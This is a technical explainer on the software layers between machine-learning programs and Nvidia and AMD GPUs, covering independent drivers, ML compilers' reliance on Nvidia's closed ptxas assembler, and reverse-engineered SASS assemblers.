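# Independent GPU Drivers and Compilers: Running AI Without the Vendor's Software

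## The software layers between a program and a GPU

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that runs many thousands of small threads at once. Chip makers first built GPUs to draw images, and the same design suits the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's work. To run code on a GPU, a program on the computer's central processor (CPU) has to reserve memory on the GPU, copy data and code there, and signal the GPU to begin. It does this through several layers of software.

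The chip's maker supplies most of the software layers between a program and a GPU. Nvidia's platform is CUDA and AMD's is ROCm. The full set, from mathematical libraries down to the code on small processors inside the GPU, is called the vendor stack. In an independent stack, someone else has replaced one or more of these layers, and it matters which ones. The easiest way to see the layers is to follow a single operation through them, such as the matrix multiplication `C = A @ B` in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, where A and B are already in GPU memory.

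### The path on an Nvidia GPU

PyTorch uses a component called the dispatcher to find the right code for the device that holds the matrices. Every tensor (an array of numbers) carries a set of keys such as CPU, CUDA and Autograd. As Orenstein explains in *How Does the Dispatcher Work?* (2026), the dispatcher adds the keys that the surrounding code has switched on, drops those it has already handled, and runs the function registered for the highest key left. The functions for the upper keys do preparatory work. Autocast, for instance, converts the inputs of a matrix multiplication to 16-bit numbers to make it run faster, then hands the call back to the dispatcher. Finally, the CUDA function turns the two tensors into a library call with memory addresses, shapes and a number format. The code for all these steps is open source.

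cuBLAS is Nvidia's closed library of linear-algebra routines, which PyTorch uses by default even where Nvidia's alternative, cuBLASLt, is also available. It contains ready-made GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on the GPU, such as one matrix multiplication, and are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. Nvidia's code alone chooses which kernel runs. In *Performance Issue*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user with an A100 GPU saw PyTorch launch kernels labelled for an older generation, measured a significant difference in speed when running the A100 versions directly, and asked how to change the selection. The reply was that cuBLAS selects kernels by its own heuristics, which PyTorch does not define.

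Nvidia compiled those GPU kernels in advance, in two stages. A compiler first turns CUDA C++ into PTX, a documented intermediate assembly language that isn't tied to any particular chip and, for example, allows unlimited registers. A closed assembler, ptxas, then turns PTX into SASS, the machine instructions that one GPU generation executes. Nvidia has published no full specification for SASS. Finn's *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel* follows a kernel that adds two vectors through both stages. The assembler packed ten or so virtual registers into seven real ones, fused separate multiplications and additions, and wrote timing information into each 128-bit SASS instruction. One field makes the hardware hold the group of threads for five cycles after the floating-point addition, because the chip does not calculate such delays itself. Outsiders know the layout of these fields only from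 experiments, so anyone who writes a rival assembler has to reverse-engineer part of the chip's design.

A compiled CUDA program can carry SASS for several GPU generations plus the PTX. If none of the SASS fits the GPU, the driver translates the PTX when the program loads, so Nvidia's driver also contains a compiler. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* states that Nvidia promises compatibility only for binaries produced by its own tools and does not support generating or editing them by hand.

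cuBLAS launches its GPU kernel by calling a runtime, the library a program uses to allocate GPU memory, load GPU kernels and start them. It gives the runtime the kernel's identity, its arguments and the number of threads. Nvidia splits this work between the CUDA runtime, which ships with the developer's toolkit, and a lower-level interface beneath it called the driver API. According to Nvidia's *The CUDA Driver API*, the driver API's library is installed with the device driver.

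That library, libcuda, is the userspace driver, the part of the driver that runs inside the application's own process. It is closed, and most of what CUDA does happens there. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, describe a stack in which the userspace driver handles most requests and passes on only those that need operating-system privileges, such as mapping memory. Its output is a stream of hardware commands, which reaches the GPU in four steps:

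1. The driver writes the commands into a region of memory, the pushbuffer.
2. It adds an eight-byte entry, with the address and length of that stretch, to a ring of such entries, the GPFIFO.
3. It advances an index that marks the newest entry.
4. It writes an identifier to a register on the GPU, the doorbell, and the GPU comes to fetch the work.

The pushbuffer and the GPFIFO together form a command queue, a memory buffer where software places commands for the GPU to fetch. In Finn's example, the launch command carried a 256-byte descriptor that included the location of the SASS, the address of the arguments and the size of the job (4,096 blocks of 256 threads).

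The doorbell is in the process's own address space, so an ordinary launch never enters the operating system. To observe launches, Yan and colleagues modified Nvidia's kernel driver to set a hardware watchpoint on the doorbell's address. The watchpoint paused the process at each write, which let them read the queue before the GPU did.

The kernel driver runs inside the operating system's kernel and controls the device. It creates the queues, maps the doorbell and manages GPU memory. Finn counted 948 calls to it from a program that launched one GPU kernel, nearly all for one-time setup. Nvidia published the source of its Linux kernel modules in May 2022. The open version became the default with driver release 560 and is the only one Nvidia supports on its Grace Hopper and Blackwell platforms (Armstrong, 2024, *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*). The release covered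 only the kernel modules, and Nvidia states that the userspace components are identical whichever version a machine loads. It also states that the open modules work only on GPUs of the Turing generation or later, because they depend on a processor that first appeared in that generation.

That processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), runs firmware, which is software for small processors inside the GPU and usually carries the vendor's signature. The kernel driver sends requests to the GSP through a pair of message queues, and the firmware does much of what the driver once did on the CPU. threedots.ovh compared file sizes in the first open release. The main binary of the closed kernel module took up 44 MB, while its open counterpart took up 6.3 MB and the GSP firmware 39 MB. These sizes somewhat overstate how much code moved to the GSP, since the closed module also bundles other firmware and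 the code for running without the GSP. Still, a large part of the driver's logic is now in a binary without public source, and that binary can refuse requests from the software above it, whoever wrote it.

The last layer is the GPU hardware. The doorbell signals the GPU's front end to read the updated index, follow the entry to the pushbuffer and fetch the commands. A hardware unit then distributes the blocks of threads among the GPU's processors, 128 of them on the RTX 4090 that Finn used, and each processor executes the SASS in groups of 32 threads. The million additions took about 11 microseconds. When the last block finishes, the GPU writes a value to an agreed memory address, and software waiting for the result checks that address for the value.

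### The path on an AMD GPU

On an AMD GPU, the matrix multiplication starts in the same PyTorch code as on an Nvidia GPU. The user still asks for a "cuda" device, and one function handles both vendors' GPUs. In the PyTorch source reproduced in Supermodel's *gemm_internal Class*, a compile-time switch decides which vendor's library the function calls. For 64-bit numbers, the AMD build falls back from AMD's hipBLASLt to the default library because hipBLASLt does not yet support them.

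On AMD GPUs, PyTorch's default linear algebra library is hipBLAS, a thin interface over AMD's rocBLAS. Both are ROCm libraries, as are hipBLASLt and Composable Kernel, another source of GPU kernels that PyTorch can use. Programmers write kernels for AMD GPUs in HIP, a language and programming interface modelled closely on CUDA. The HIP compiler builds on LLVM, an open compiler framework, and produces machine code for a given AMD GPU without a closed assembler like Nvidia's ptxas. AMD also publishes manuals for its instruction sets, so outsiders can start from documentation when generating code for its GPUs, whereas those targeting Nvidia GPUs below PTX have to start by experimenting.

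AMD's runtime also has two layers. HIP takes the launch call and passes it to a lower library, called ROCR-Runtime in AMD's *What is ROCm?*. This library does roughly the same job as libcuda, writing a launch packet into a command queue and ringing a doorbell, but its source code is public. The kernel driver, amdgpu, is part of Linux. The guide *compute infrastructure for ml workloads* points out that amdgpu is a single module, while Nvidia's driver consists of four cooperating modules.

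AMD's GPU software is open above the firmware layer. For compute work, the Micro Engine Compute (MEC) is the command processor that reads the queues, and on recent GPUs the Micro Engine Scheduler (MES) assigns queues to it. Both run closed firmware, and the MES firmware has been the subject of a public dispute.

### Vulkan, and what each project replaces

Vulkan, an alternative to CUDA and HIP, is an open programming interface for graphics and compute that many GPU makers support. Nvidia's driver offers it alongside CUDA, and the same Vulkan program can run on GPUs from several makers. On Linux, most free userspace drivers are part of Mesa, an open-source project that implements Vulkan for a wide range of chips. A Vulkan program does not use CUDA's libraries, runtime or PTX, but it still needs a userspace driver, a kernel driver and firmware.

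"Running without CUDA" can mean very different things because there are so many layers. The company Modular makes MAX, a platform that runs AI models on GPUs. Gonsolo asked on Modular's forum whether MAX would work with the free drivers, since Modular is "all about doing without CUDA". Another participant answered that MAX avoids CUDA's libraries but relies on the closed userspace driver, which Nvidia also calls CUDA.

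The table applies the layer model to the main independent projects. Its entries for tinygrad come from tinygrad's *AM Driver* and *Runtimes*, those for NVK from Mesa, those for Nova from the Linux kernel documentation's *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers*, those for *LibreCUDA* from a repost of the project's own description, and those for the assemblers from Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*.

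| Project | What it replaces | Vendor parts it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| tinygrad | Libraries, runtime and userspace driver on Nvidia and AMD GPUs; on AMD's RDNA3 and RDNA4 generations also the kernel driver | Firmware; on Nvidia GPUs usually also Nvidia's compiler |
| NVK | Nvidia's userspace driver for Vulkan, with its own compiler to SASS | Firmware |
| Nova | Nvidia's kernel driver, on GPUs with a GSP | GSP firmware |
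| LibreCUDA | The CUDA driver API (libcuda) | Nvidia's open kernel modules, firmware and a compiler that produces SASS |
| ZLUDA | CUDA's driver API and libraries, so that compiled CUDA programs run on AMD GPUs | AMD's runtime, libraries, kernel driver and firmware |
| SCALE | Nvidia's CUDA compiler and runtime, so that CUDA source code compiles for AMD GPUs | AMD's libraries, lower-level runtime, kernel driver and firmware |
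| Reverse-engineered assemblers (asfermi, maxas) | ptxas, each for one older Nvidia generation | Nvidia's userspace and kernel drivers, and firmware |

### Why people replace the layers

Independent drivers have practical advantages. The owners of an open driver can repair faults themselves, whereas users of closed code have to report them and wait. A new driver may also be more reliable. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* presents Nova as a chance to build a more dependable and maintainable driver in Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors. Independent drivers can also support hardware setups that the vendor does not. tinygrad offers a driver for AMD and Nvidia GPUs connected to a Mac through a Thunderbolt or USB4 port, a combination for which neither maker supplies a compute stack.

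Without further work, code written for CUDA runs only on Nvidia GPUs, so a company with years of CUDA code cannot simply buy the cheapest GPU. ZLUDA and SCALE address this lock-in directly. Replacing Nvidia's kernel driver does not reduce it, because the replacement is still a driver for Nvidia GPUs.

Another motive is to learn what the software does. Nvidia's profiling tools report one duration for a whole operation, and Yan and colleagues argue that this hides how much of the time is spent in the hardware and how much in the driver. They captured the commands to get this detail. CUDA Graphs, a feature that records a series of launches so they can be repeated with less overhead, became faster in newer releases, which also used fewer commands and submitted them more efficiently.

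The layers also matter to compute governance, the part of AI policy that works by controlling who may have AI chips and what the chips may run. A government or vendor that wants a check on large training runs has to put it somewhere in the stack, and it will affect only programs that use that layer. A limit inside cuBLAS would not affect frameworks such as tinygrad that generate their own GPU kernels. A limit inside libcuda would not affect programs that fill the command queue themselves, as Yan and colleagues did for data copies by programming the GPU's copy engines without going through CUDA.

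A check in the kernel driver would apply to every program on the machine, whatever library it used. But the kernel driver sets up queues and does not handle individual launches, and an administrator can load a different driver. A check in the firmware would be harder to avoid, as long as the GPU accepts only code signed by the vendor, but it is difficult to know what to check for at that level. PyTorch has access to the whole model, whereas the GSP receives requests for memory and queues, which look much the same whether the job is training a language model or simulating the weather.

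## How machine-learning compilers depend on the vendor's assembler

A program that generates its own GPU kernels avoids cuBLAS, but it still has to turn those kernels into SASS. Machine-learning compilers exist because a library offers only the kernels its developers wrote in advance. A compiler can merge consecutive operations of a model into one kernel, which saves writing each intermediate result to memory and reading it back. In *Deep Learning Compilers*, Wen, Wang and Jiao (2026) measured speedups of up to 8.21 times from PyTorch's compiler on an RTX A6000 where the operations suited merging, and limited gains elsewhere. They also describe how these compilers optimize the model as a graph of operations, convert the result into the intermediate form of a traditional compiler, and rely on that compiler for the machine code. On an Nvidia GPU, Nvidia's software nearly always produces the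 final machine instructions.

### One kernel through Triton

Triton is an open-source language and compiler from OpenAI for writing GPU kernels in Python. PyTorch's own compiler generates Triton code by default, so many people use Triton without ever writing any. This kernel multiplies an array by a number, adds a second array and stores the result:

```python
@triton.jit
def scale_and_add(src, addend, dest, factor, count, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
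    idx = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    valid = idx < count
    scaled = factor * tl.load(src + idx, mask=valid)
    total = scaled + tl.load(addend + idx, mask=valid)
    tl.store(dest + idx, total, mask=valid)
```

The code describes work on a tile, here `BLOCK` consecutive numbers. Many copies of the kernel run side by side, and each uses its `program_id` to find which part of the array to process. The mask switches off positions past the end of the array.

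PyTorch published every stage of compilation for a nearly identical kernel that adds two arrays but omits the multiplication. Each array held 98,432 numbers, divided into tiles of 1,024, so the Tesla V100 GPU ran 97 copies of the kernel, the last of which had only 128 numbers to add. The table shows the addition at each stage.

| Form | The addition in that form | Software that produces the form |
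|---|---|---|
| Triton source | `x + y` | (the programmer writes it) |
| Triton IR | `arith.addf %9, %12 : tensor<1024xf32>` | Triton, open |
| TritonGPU IR | `arith.addf %9, %12 : tensor<1024xf32, #blocked>` | Triton, open |
| LLVM IR | `fadd float %23, %43` | Triton, open |
| PTX | `add.f32 %f17, %f1, %f9` | LLVM, open |
| SASS | `FADD`, or part of a fused multiply-add | ptxas, closed |

Triton's compiler translates the Python function's syntax tree into Triton IR, a hardware-independent intermediate representation (IR) in which a tile of 1,024 numbers is still a single value. The multiplication by `factor` would appear here as one more line above the addition.

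TritonGPU IR adds a plan for dividing the tile among threads. In PyTorch's example, the `#blocked` layout gives each thread four neighbouring numbers at a time and uses four warps, which are groups of 32 threads that execute together. These 128 threads cover 512 numbers in one pass, so each thread takes a second group of four to cover the rest of the tile. Triton IR and TritonGPU IR are both dialects (sets of operations and types) of MLIR, a part of the LLVM project for building compilers with several levels of representation.

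In LLVM IR the tile is gone, and each thread adds two ordinary numbers. LLVM's Nvidia back end, NVPTX, turns this into PTX. All the code up to this point is open, and a developer can print each form, as PyTorch did. Triton then calls ptxas, as the Chinese-language introduction *OpenAI/Triton MLIR 迁移工作简介* explains, and ptxas writes a cubin, Nvidia's file format for SASS.

An ordinary assembler translates instructions more or less one for one, but ptxas also makes many decisions about registers and timing. *PTXAS v13.0*, a reference based on static analysis of the binary, describes a 37.7 MB program with no LLVM code in it. *Embedded ptxas*, from the same project, reports that the code includes instruction selection, register allocation and instruction scheduling, which are the main jobs of a compiler's back end. The details are less certain because they come from decompiled code, but the general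 picture agrees with what Finn saw when comparing the PTX and SASS of one kernel.

### The copies of ptxas

Nvidia distributes this translator in several ways. The CUDA toolkit, Nvidia's developer package, contains ptxas as a program, and Nvidia's *NVCC* describes how the company's C++ compiler passes PTX to it. Nvidia also offers a library, documented in *PTX Compiler APIs*, that lets an application translate PTX without starting another program. *Embedded ptxas* reports another copy inside nvlink, Nvidia's linker for GPU code, where it makes up about 95% of the 25.2 MB of program code. Triton's Python package has also included its own ptxas binary, so Triton works on machines without the toolkit.

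Because the driver can also translate PTX, a program can ship only PTX, run on a machine without the toolkit, and still depend on Nvidia's closed code as much as before. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* notes that the toolkit stopped including the driver on Windows with version 13.1 and on Linux with version 13.4. Running any CUDA application still requires a compatible driver. A project that advertises that it needs no CUDA toolkit may therefore still rely on the driver to generate the SASS.

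### XLA, TVM and Mojo

XLA, Google's compiler for machine-learning models, follows the same last steps as Triton. It lowers the model to LLVM IR and uses LLVM's NVPTX back end to write PTX for Nvidia's driver interface. LLVM's *User Guide for NVPTX Back-end* describes that stage. MLIR, which is part of the LLVM project, can also produce a finished binary by calling Nvidia's closed-source ptxas or its PTX compiler library. To find ptxas, MLIR searches the toolkit path in its options, then the system's search path, then the default location of a CUDA installation.

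Apache TVM, another open machine-learning compiler, can also lower models through LLVM, or it can use NVRTC, Nvidia's library for compiling CUDA C++ while a program runs. TVM's *Source code for tvm_ffi.cpp.nvrtc* contains a function that takes CUDA C++ as text and uses NVRTC to return a cubin. On this route, Nvidia's software optimizes the code before it becomes PTX and also translates the PTX into machine code.

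A project can also hand its code to Nvidia's tools at an intermediate stage, as LLVM IR. Nvidia's own C++ compiler converts GPU code to LLVM IR and passes it to libNVVM, a closed library. Rust GPU's *The CUDA Pipeline* explains that libNVVM accepts a subset of LLVM IR, optimizes it and lowers it further. Triton and XLA use LLVM's open back end instead, which lets them inspect and repair more of the compiler, but their code still has to go through ptxas or its equivalent in the driver.

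Modular's programming language Mojo and its MAX platform also depend on Nvidia's assembler, ptxas. Modular began compiling kernels ahead of time with the library form of ptxas because users otherwise had to run a model several times before every kernel variant it needed was compiled. According to Modular's *Support for older NVIDIA GPUs and drivers in Mojo and MAX*, this limited Mojo and MAX to the hardware and drivers that the library's version supported. When Modular later moved to the CUDA 13 version to support new hardware, it lost support for GPUs older than the Turing generation and drivers older than release 580. Its workaround, an option to use a ptxas that the user has installed separately, still relies on Nvidia's assembler.

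### AMD's compiler is open to the end

When Triton compiles for an AMD GPU, it keeps its early stages and changes the later ones. LLVM's AMD back end does the work that ptxas does for Nvidia GPUs, such as choosing instructions and allocating registers, and emits the chip's machine code. Anyone can read, change and build the back end's source code.

Triton's 3.7 release notes illustrate the practical difference. On the AMD side, contributors added an option to swap MIR, the form in which LLVM holds machine instructions before encoding them. They also turned off a 16-bit register feature in the assembler for one GPU family and extended Triton's list of the chips' matrix instructions. On the Nvidia side, developers repeatedly raised the ptxas version for the Blackwell generation and then reverted it. They also removed a workaround that was no longer needed for a ptxas bug on one older chip family.

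Open back ends have bugs too. The same notes list several LLVM updates, one of which the developers reverted on the release branch for stability, and an infinite loop introduced by a newer LLVM revision. They also list many bug fixes for AMD, including fixes for compiler crashes. But Triton's developers could trace a fault in LLVM to a line of source code and change it. When the fault is in ptxas, they can work around it, choose another version or wait for Nvidia to fix it.

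### Tile IR moves more of the work into Nvidia's compiler

PTX describes what a single thread does, which suits ordinary arithmetic. But the fastest matrix multiplication on an Nvidia GPU uses its tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers at once and change with each generation. A compiler that goes through PTX has to know how to arrange data for each generation's tensor cores. Much of the Nvidia section in Triton's release notes concerns this kind of work.

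In CUDA 13.1, released in December 2025, Nvidia introduced a second route called CUDA Tile, which has its own intermediate language, Tile IR, alongside PTX. In Nvidia's specification, the basic unit of execution is the tile block, which works on whole tiles of an array. The programmer or compiler divides the data into tiles, and Nvidia's compiler maps them to threads, memory levels and tensor cores. The slides *Intro to CUDA Tile* (2026) present Tile IR as a natural target for third-party compilers. Nvidia extended the tile model to C++ in CUDA 13.3.

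A programmer who writes a Tile IR kernel leaves the number of threads per block and the amount of shared memory, the fast memory that threads in a block share, to the compiler. In the example in NVIDIA's *CUDA Tile IR*, a host program starts the kernel with the same driver function as any other, but the arguments that used to set the number of threads per block must all be 1, and the one for shared memory must be 0.

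Part of Tile IR is open source. Nvidia has published the MLIR dialect, the code that reads and writes its bytecode, Python bindings and a suite of conformance tests, all under the Apache 2.0 licence with LLVM's exceptions. It accepts bug reports but no outside contributions for now. The published code ends at the bytecode. Either `tileiras`, a tool in the CUDA toolkit, compiles the bytecode into a cubin for a particular GPU, or the driver does so when the program loads. PTX is similarly split between a public definition and a closed translator, but the closed part of Tile IR does more of the compilation.

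Triton can leave more or less of the compilation to Nvidia's software, and users choose between two routes for each kernel. On the PTX route, Triton's open compiler picks the layout, such as the four numbers per thread in PyTorch's example. *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* describes an experimental back end that passes whole tiles to Nvidia's software and leaves the layout to it. When Nvidia presented it, the new back end required CUDA 13.1 and a Blackwell GPU, users had to build it from source, and it lacked some of Triton's operations. It also ran slowly on kernels that compute a separate pointer for every element, as the kernel above does with `src + idx`. Nvidia advised users to return to the PTX route for the time being or rewrite the code to pass the array's shape and strides instead.

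If Nvidia keeps its promises, a Tile IR kernel written for one generation's tensor cores would compile efficiently for the next without changes, and a small project would not need experts on each chip. But a project that adopts Tile IR gives up its own layout decisions. The specification provides hints that let users recover some control. Anyone replacing the closed part would also have to write a compiler much larger than a PTX assembler.

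### Numbat and the route through Vulkan

Vulkan avoids PTX by taking kernels in SPIR-V, a standard binary intermediate language that serves the same purpose as PTX does in CUDA. The GPU's Vulkan driver then translates SPIR-V into machine code. *Numbat* (Tran and Dang, 2026) describes a machine-learning stack that uses both Vulkan and CUDA.

Numbat, a training and inference framework written in the general-purpose systems language Zig, has two Vulkan paths. In the older one, the developers write kernels in GLSL, a graphics shading language, and compile them to SPIR-V in advance. This path covers the full set of operators, both forward and gradient, and uses the tensor cores through a Vulkan feature for multiplying matrices in 16-bit precision. In the newer one, the developers write the kernels in Zig, and the compiler that builds the framework also compiles them to SPIR-V. The library includes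 the compiled kernels, so users need no toolkit or shader compiler. In the paper's words, "the machine needs a display driver and nothing else".

Nvidia's own driver contains the closed code that turns SPIR-V into SASS, so on a machine with that driver, Numbat no longer needs the toolkit but still depends on Nvidia's translation. However, the user can replace this translator. With Mesa's NVK driver, the same kernels would reach the GPU without any Nvidia compiler. For PTX, the independent assemblers asfermi and maxas cover only older chips.

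Tran and Dang list only Numbat's CPU and CUDA back ends as in production use, so its production work on Nvidia GPUs still goes through CUDA. The CUDA back end calls the driver API directly instead of using the CUDA runtime, but it uses cuBLAS for all matrix products and cuDNN, Nvidia's neural-network library, for some convolutions. The developers used Nvidia's libraries wherever profiling showed them to be faster. Numbat also generates merged kernels and compiles them with NVRTC, as TVM does. Merging kernels cut the time per batch in one speech-recognition model from 258 to 23 milliseconds.

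The paper's description of Numbat as free of third-party runtime dependencies is true of the framework's own code, and perhaps of the Vulkan paths if the display driver counts as part of the machine. It is not true of the back end in production use, which loads Nvidia's libraries when it runs. The paper's strongest checks don't cover Vulkan either. The developers compared each operator's results on the CPU with those on the CUDA back end, then trained an image-detection model for 500 epochs on three RTX 3090 cards.

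### What the dependence gives Nvidia

Nvidia controls instruction scheduling and register assignment because its assembler, ptxas, does both. A Triton developer can change the layout of a tile but not these steps. If the result is slow or wrong, the developer can rephrase the PTX and hope for better output, as Triton did to work around a bug until its 3.7 release. Tile IR would also give Nvidia control over tile layout.

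The dependence is clearest with new chips, because ptxas must recognize a chip's name before it can produce code for it. In *Running Llama-3.1-8B-FP4 get triton error*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, a user tried to run one of Nvidia's published language models on a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop machine for AI work. Triton stopped with an error that `sm_121a`, the name of the machine's GPU architecture, was not defined. The user had listed a setting that pointed Triton to the toolkit's ptxas, but the error came from a second copy, `ptxas-blackwell`. Triton 3.7 added a setting to replace that copy too. In another thread, *DGX Spark (SM121) Software Support is Severely Lacking*, a reply said that Triton's developers built it against CUDA 12.8 and that version 3.6.0 contained fixes for the chip. Before those fixes, Triton's otherwise open compiler was unreliable on a computer Nvidia was already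 selling.

Old chips lose support in the same way. The V100 in PyTorch's walkthrough belongs to the Volta generation, which predates Turing, so the CUDA 13 tools no longer produce code for it. Libraries also drop old chips. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that newer versions of cuDNN left Volta out, so PyTorch could not update cuDNN while it kept Volta. Owners of such cards can stay on older software, but they miss whatever comes later. PyTorch's builds for CUDA 12.6 still covered chips back to the Maxwell generation.

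Licensing also gives Nvidia control. Because ptxas is proprietary, a project that ships a copy, as Triton does, must follow Nvidia's licence terms, which Nvidia may change for later versions. The permissive licence on Tile IR's published code does not cover `tileiras`.

These episodes depended on which chip and software version a person had, not on what a kernel computed, so they are not evidence that Nvidia has used its assembler to restrict workloads. Nvidia could in principle make ptxas reject kernels because of what they compute, and such a check would affect Triton, XLA, TVM and Mojo together. The check would be crude, since ptxas receives individual kernels and never the whole model. It would also be easy to avoid on existing hardware, because the copies of ptxas people already have would keep working offline for the chips they support, and kernels already compiled to SASS need no assembler.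 The check would be harder to avoid on a new generation of GPUs, because no older copy of ptxas could produce code for them.

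## Reverse-engineered assemblers for Nvidia's instruction set

Running code on an Nvidia GPU without ptxas requires another program that produces SASS, and Nvidia has not published enough information to write one. Outsiders have been working out the missing details by experiment since the first CUDA GPUs. Most of their assemblers covered one or two GPU generations before development stopped. The exception is NAK, a compiler inside Mesa that many Linux users now run every day as part of their graphics driver.

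### What Nvidia publishes about SASS

Nvidia ships two tools that turn SASS back into readable text. According to Nvidia's *CUDA Binary Utilities*, cuobjdump can extract GPU code from an ordinary compiled program. The other tool, nvdisasm, reads only cubins but can also analyse a kernel's control flow. The same manual briefly describes most of the hardware's instructions. Mesa recommends the PTX manual as another source of hints, because a few PTX instructions, such as `redux`, are nearly identical to the SASS instructions of the same name.

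A reader can learn from these documents that `FADD R9, R2, R4` adds the numbers in registers 2 and 4 and puts the sum in register 9. Nvidia leaves out which of the instruction's 128 bits hold the operation and the register numbers, how many cycles pass before the sum is ready, and which delays the hardware requires between instructions, all of which an assembler's developer has to know. Its manual often omits graphics-only instructions too, so Mesa's developers consult the compiler in their own older driver for those.

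### Working out the encoding

The basic method is almost as old as CUDA. On Nvidia's forum, in *Cubin assembler is now available decuda 0.4.0 released*, the developer of decuda, a disassembler for the first CUDA GPUs, described compiling many small test kernels, comparing the outputs to isolate single instructions, and then working out the operation codes and operands.

Suppose that two PTX fragments compile to instructions that nvdisasm prints as `FADD R9, R2, R4` and `FADD R9, R2, R5`. The lower halves of these instructions, in hexadecimal, are:

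```
FADD R9, R2, R4     0x0000000402097221
FADD R9, R2, R5     0x0000000502097221
FADD R9, R2, -R4    0x8000000402097221
```

The first two lines differ in a single digit, which must belong to the number of the second input register. The third line subtracts R4, and only the top bit changes, so the top bit negates the second input. With enough such comparisons, one can map the whole instruction.

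PTX is a clumsy way to produce specific machine instructions, because ptxas decides the final registers and instructions. Experimenters therefore compile many fragments to see every case, or edit the bits of a finished cubin and use nvdisasm to decode the result. Later projects automated this. Mesa's developers use encodings for the Ada and Hopper generations that Kuter Dinel generated with a solver, and a list of operation codes that an NVK contributor named Mel extracted from nvdisasm's error messages. *DocumentSASS* reports finding encodings and instruction latencies inside Nvidia's own tools. The project looked there because Nvidia's compiler needs the latencies to schedule instructions well.

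Encoding instructions correctly is not enough, because the disassembler prints an instruction's name without specifying every detail of its behaviour. NAK's developers run two sets of tests. One checks NAK's encodings against nvdisasm. The other runs single instructions on a GPU and compares the results with a software model of each instruction, which catches mistakes about details such as rounding.

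### The timing fields, and one instruction decoded

A typical desktop CPU checks in hardware whether an instruction's inputs are ready. Nvidia has left most of this work to the compiler since the Kepler generation. On Maxwell GPUs, every three 64-bit instructions share an extra 64-bit word that holds 21 timing bits for each. Since Volta, each instruction has been 128 bits long, including its own 21 timing bits.

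A kernel might load a number from memory into R4, add it to R2, and store the sum. The load takes an unpredictable time, so the compiler assigns it one of six numbered barriers, say number 2, as its write barrier. The barrier clears when the load has written R4. The addition has a wait mask with one bit per barrier, and the hardware delays the addition until every barrier selected in the mask has cleared.

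The addition takes a fixed time, so it needs no barrier. Instead, the compiler sets a stall count, the number of cycles before the same warp may issue its next instruction. The store may read its registers some time after it issues. If a later instruction overwrites R9, the compiler can give the store a read barrier, which clears once the store has read its inputs.

Two more fields affect only speed. The yield hint influences whether the scheduler moves on to another warp. The reuse flags keep an input in a small cache beside the arithmetic units, so the next instruction can use it without another read from the main registers.

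The full addition, with a wait on barrier 2, has the lower half `0x0000000402097221` and the upper half `0x004fca0000000000`. It decodes as follows.

| Bits | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0x21 | Floating-point addition |
| 9–11 | 1 | The second input is a register |
| 12–15 | 7 | Execute unconditionally |
| 16–23 | 9 | Put the result in R9 |
| 24–31 | 2 | First input is R2 |
| 32–39 | 4 | Second input is R4 |
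| 40–104 | 0 | Options such as negation and rounding, all at their defaults |
| 105–108 | 5 | Stall count: five cycles |
| 109 | 0 | Yield hint; outsiders usually read 0 as favouring a switch to another warp |
| 110–112 | 7 | Write barrier: none |
| 113–115 | 7 | Read barrier: none |
| 116–121 | 000100 | Wait mask: barrier 2 |
| 122–125 | 0 | Register reuse: none |
| 126–127 | 0 | No known use |

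If the stall count is too low, the store reads R9 before the sum arrives and writes an old value to memory, and the GPU reports no error. If the count is too high, the kernel is correct but slow. Reverse engineers measure latencies by lowering the count one cycle at a time until the answers go wrong. An assembler developer who doesn't know the exact latency can choose a safely high count and accept the loss of speed.

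### Assemblers that covered one or two generations

The early tools let programmers write SASS by hand. *Cubin Utilities* (laanwj, 2010) presents decuda for the G8x and G9x generations and cudasm, an assembler for G8x. In a forum thread, decuda's developer reported removing instructions and registers from some kernels and gaining some speed by moving instructions out of loops, but had not yet measured the timing of individual instructions. The Cubin Utilities repository has been read-only since December 2021. asfermi let programmers write SASS by hand for the Fermi generation.

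maxas, for the Maxwell generation, had the clearest commercial motive. Scott Gray wrote it, and the code belonged to Nervana Systems, a deep-learning company that Intel later bought. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News summarised Gray's account in 2015. Gray had studied Nvidia's matrix multiplication and concluded that Nvidia wrote it with an internal assembler that it did not give to developers. His own 32-bit version was, he claimed, almost 5% faster than Nvidia's and faster than anything possible in PTX. That is a developer's claim about one routine on one generation, and it reaches us second-hand. Still, a gain of 5% over a heavily tuned library is plausible, because someone writing SASS controls the registers, barriers and reuse flags that ptxas otherwise chooses. The notice on Gray's *Assembler for NVIDIA Maxwell architecture* states that Intel has stopped all maintenance.

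TuringAs is an assembler for Volta and Turing GPUs. Its developers announced it on Nvidia's forum in *An open-source SASS assembler for Volta and Turing GPUs*, and used it for two optimisation projects that academic conferences accepted for 2020. One was Winograd convolution, which applies image filters with fewer multiplications, and the other was 16-bit matrix multiplication on Turing's tensor cores. Outsiders could therefore already program the tensor cores directly, below PTX, six years ago. HKBU-HPML's copy of the repository, *TuringAs*, lists no supported hardware newer than Turing.

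CuAssembler was meant to cover more GPU generations. Its developers listed Pascal, Volta, Turing and Ampere, and expected to add others easily because a program can probe most of the instruction set automatically. They also described the library as still in its infancy. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded no change to the original repository after April 2023.

A person using any of these assemblers still writes each kernel by hand or edits one that ptxas produced. A machine-learning framework that generates thousands of kernels needs a compiler that chooses the registers and timing itself. *An LLVM-based Open-Source Compiler for NVIDIA GPUs* (Yan, Wang and Chu, 2022) describes one called GASS for Volta, Turing and Ampere. The paper reports a significant speedup over LLVM's algorithms, which are easier to beat than ptxas. It also calls GASS the first open-source compiler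 to target SASS, although Mesa's older Nvidia driver already had a compiler that generated machine code for graphics programs.

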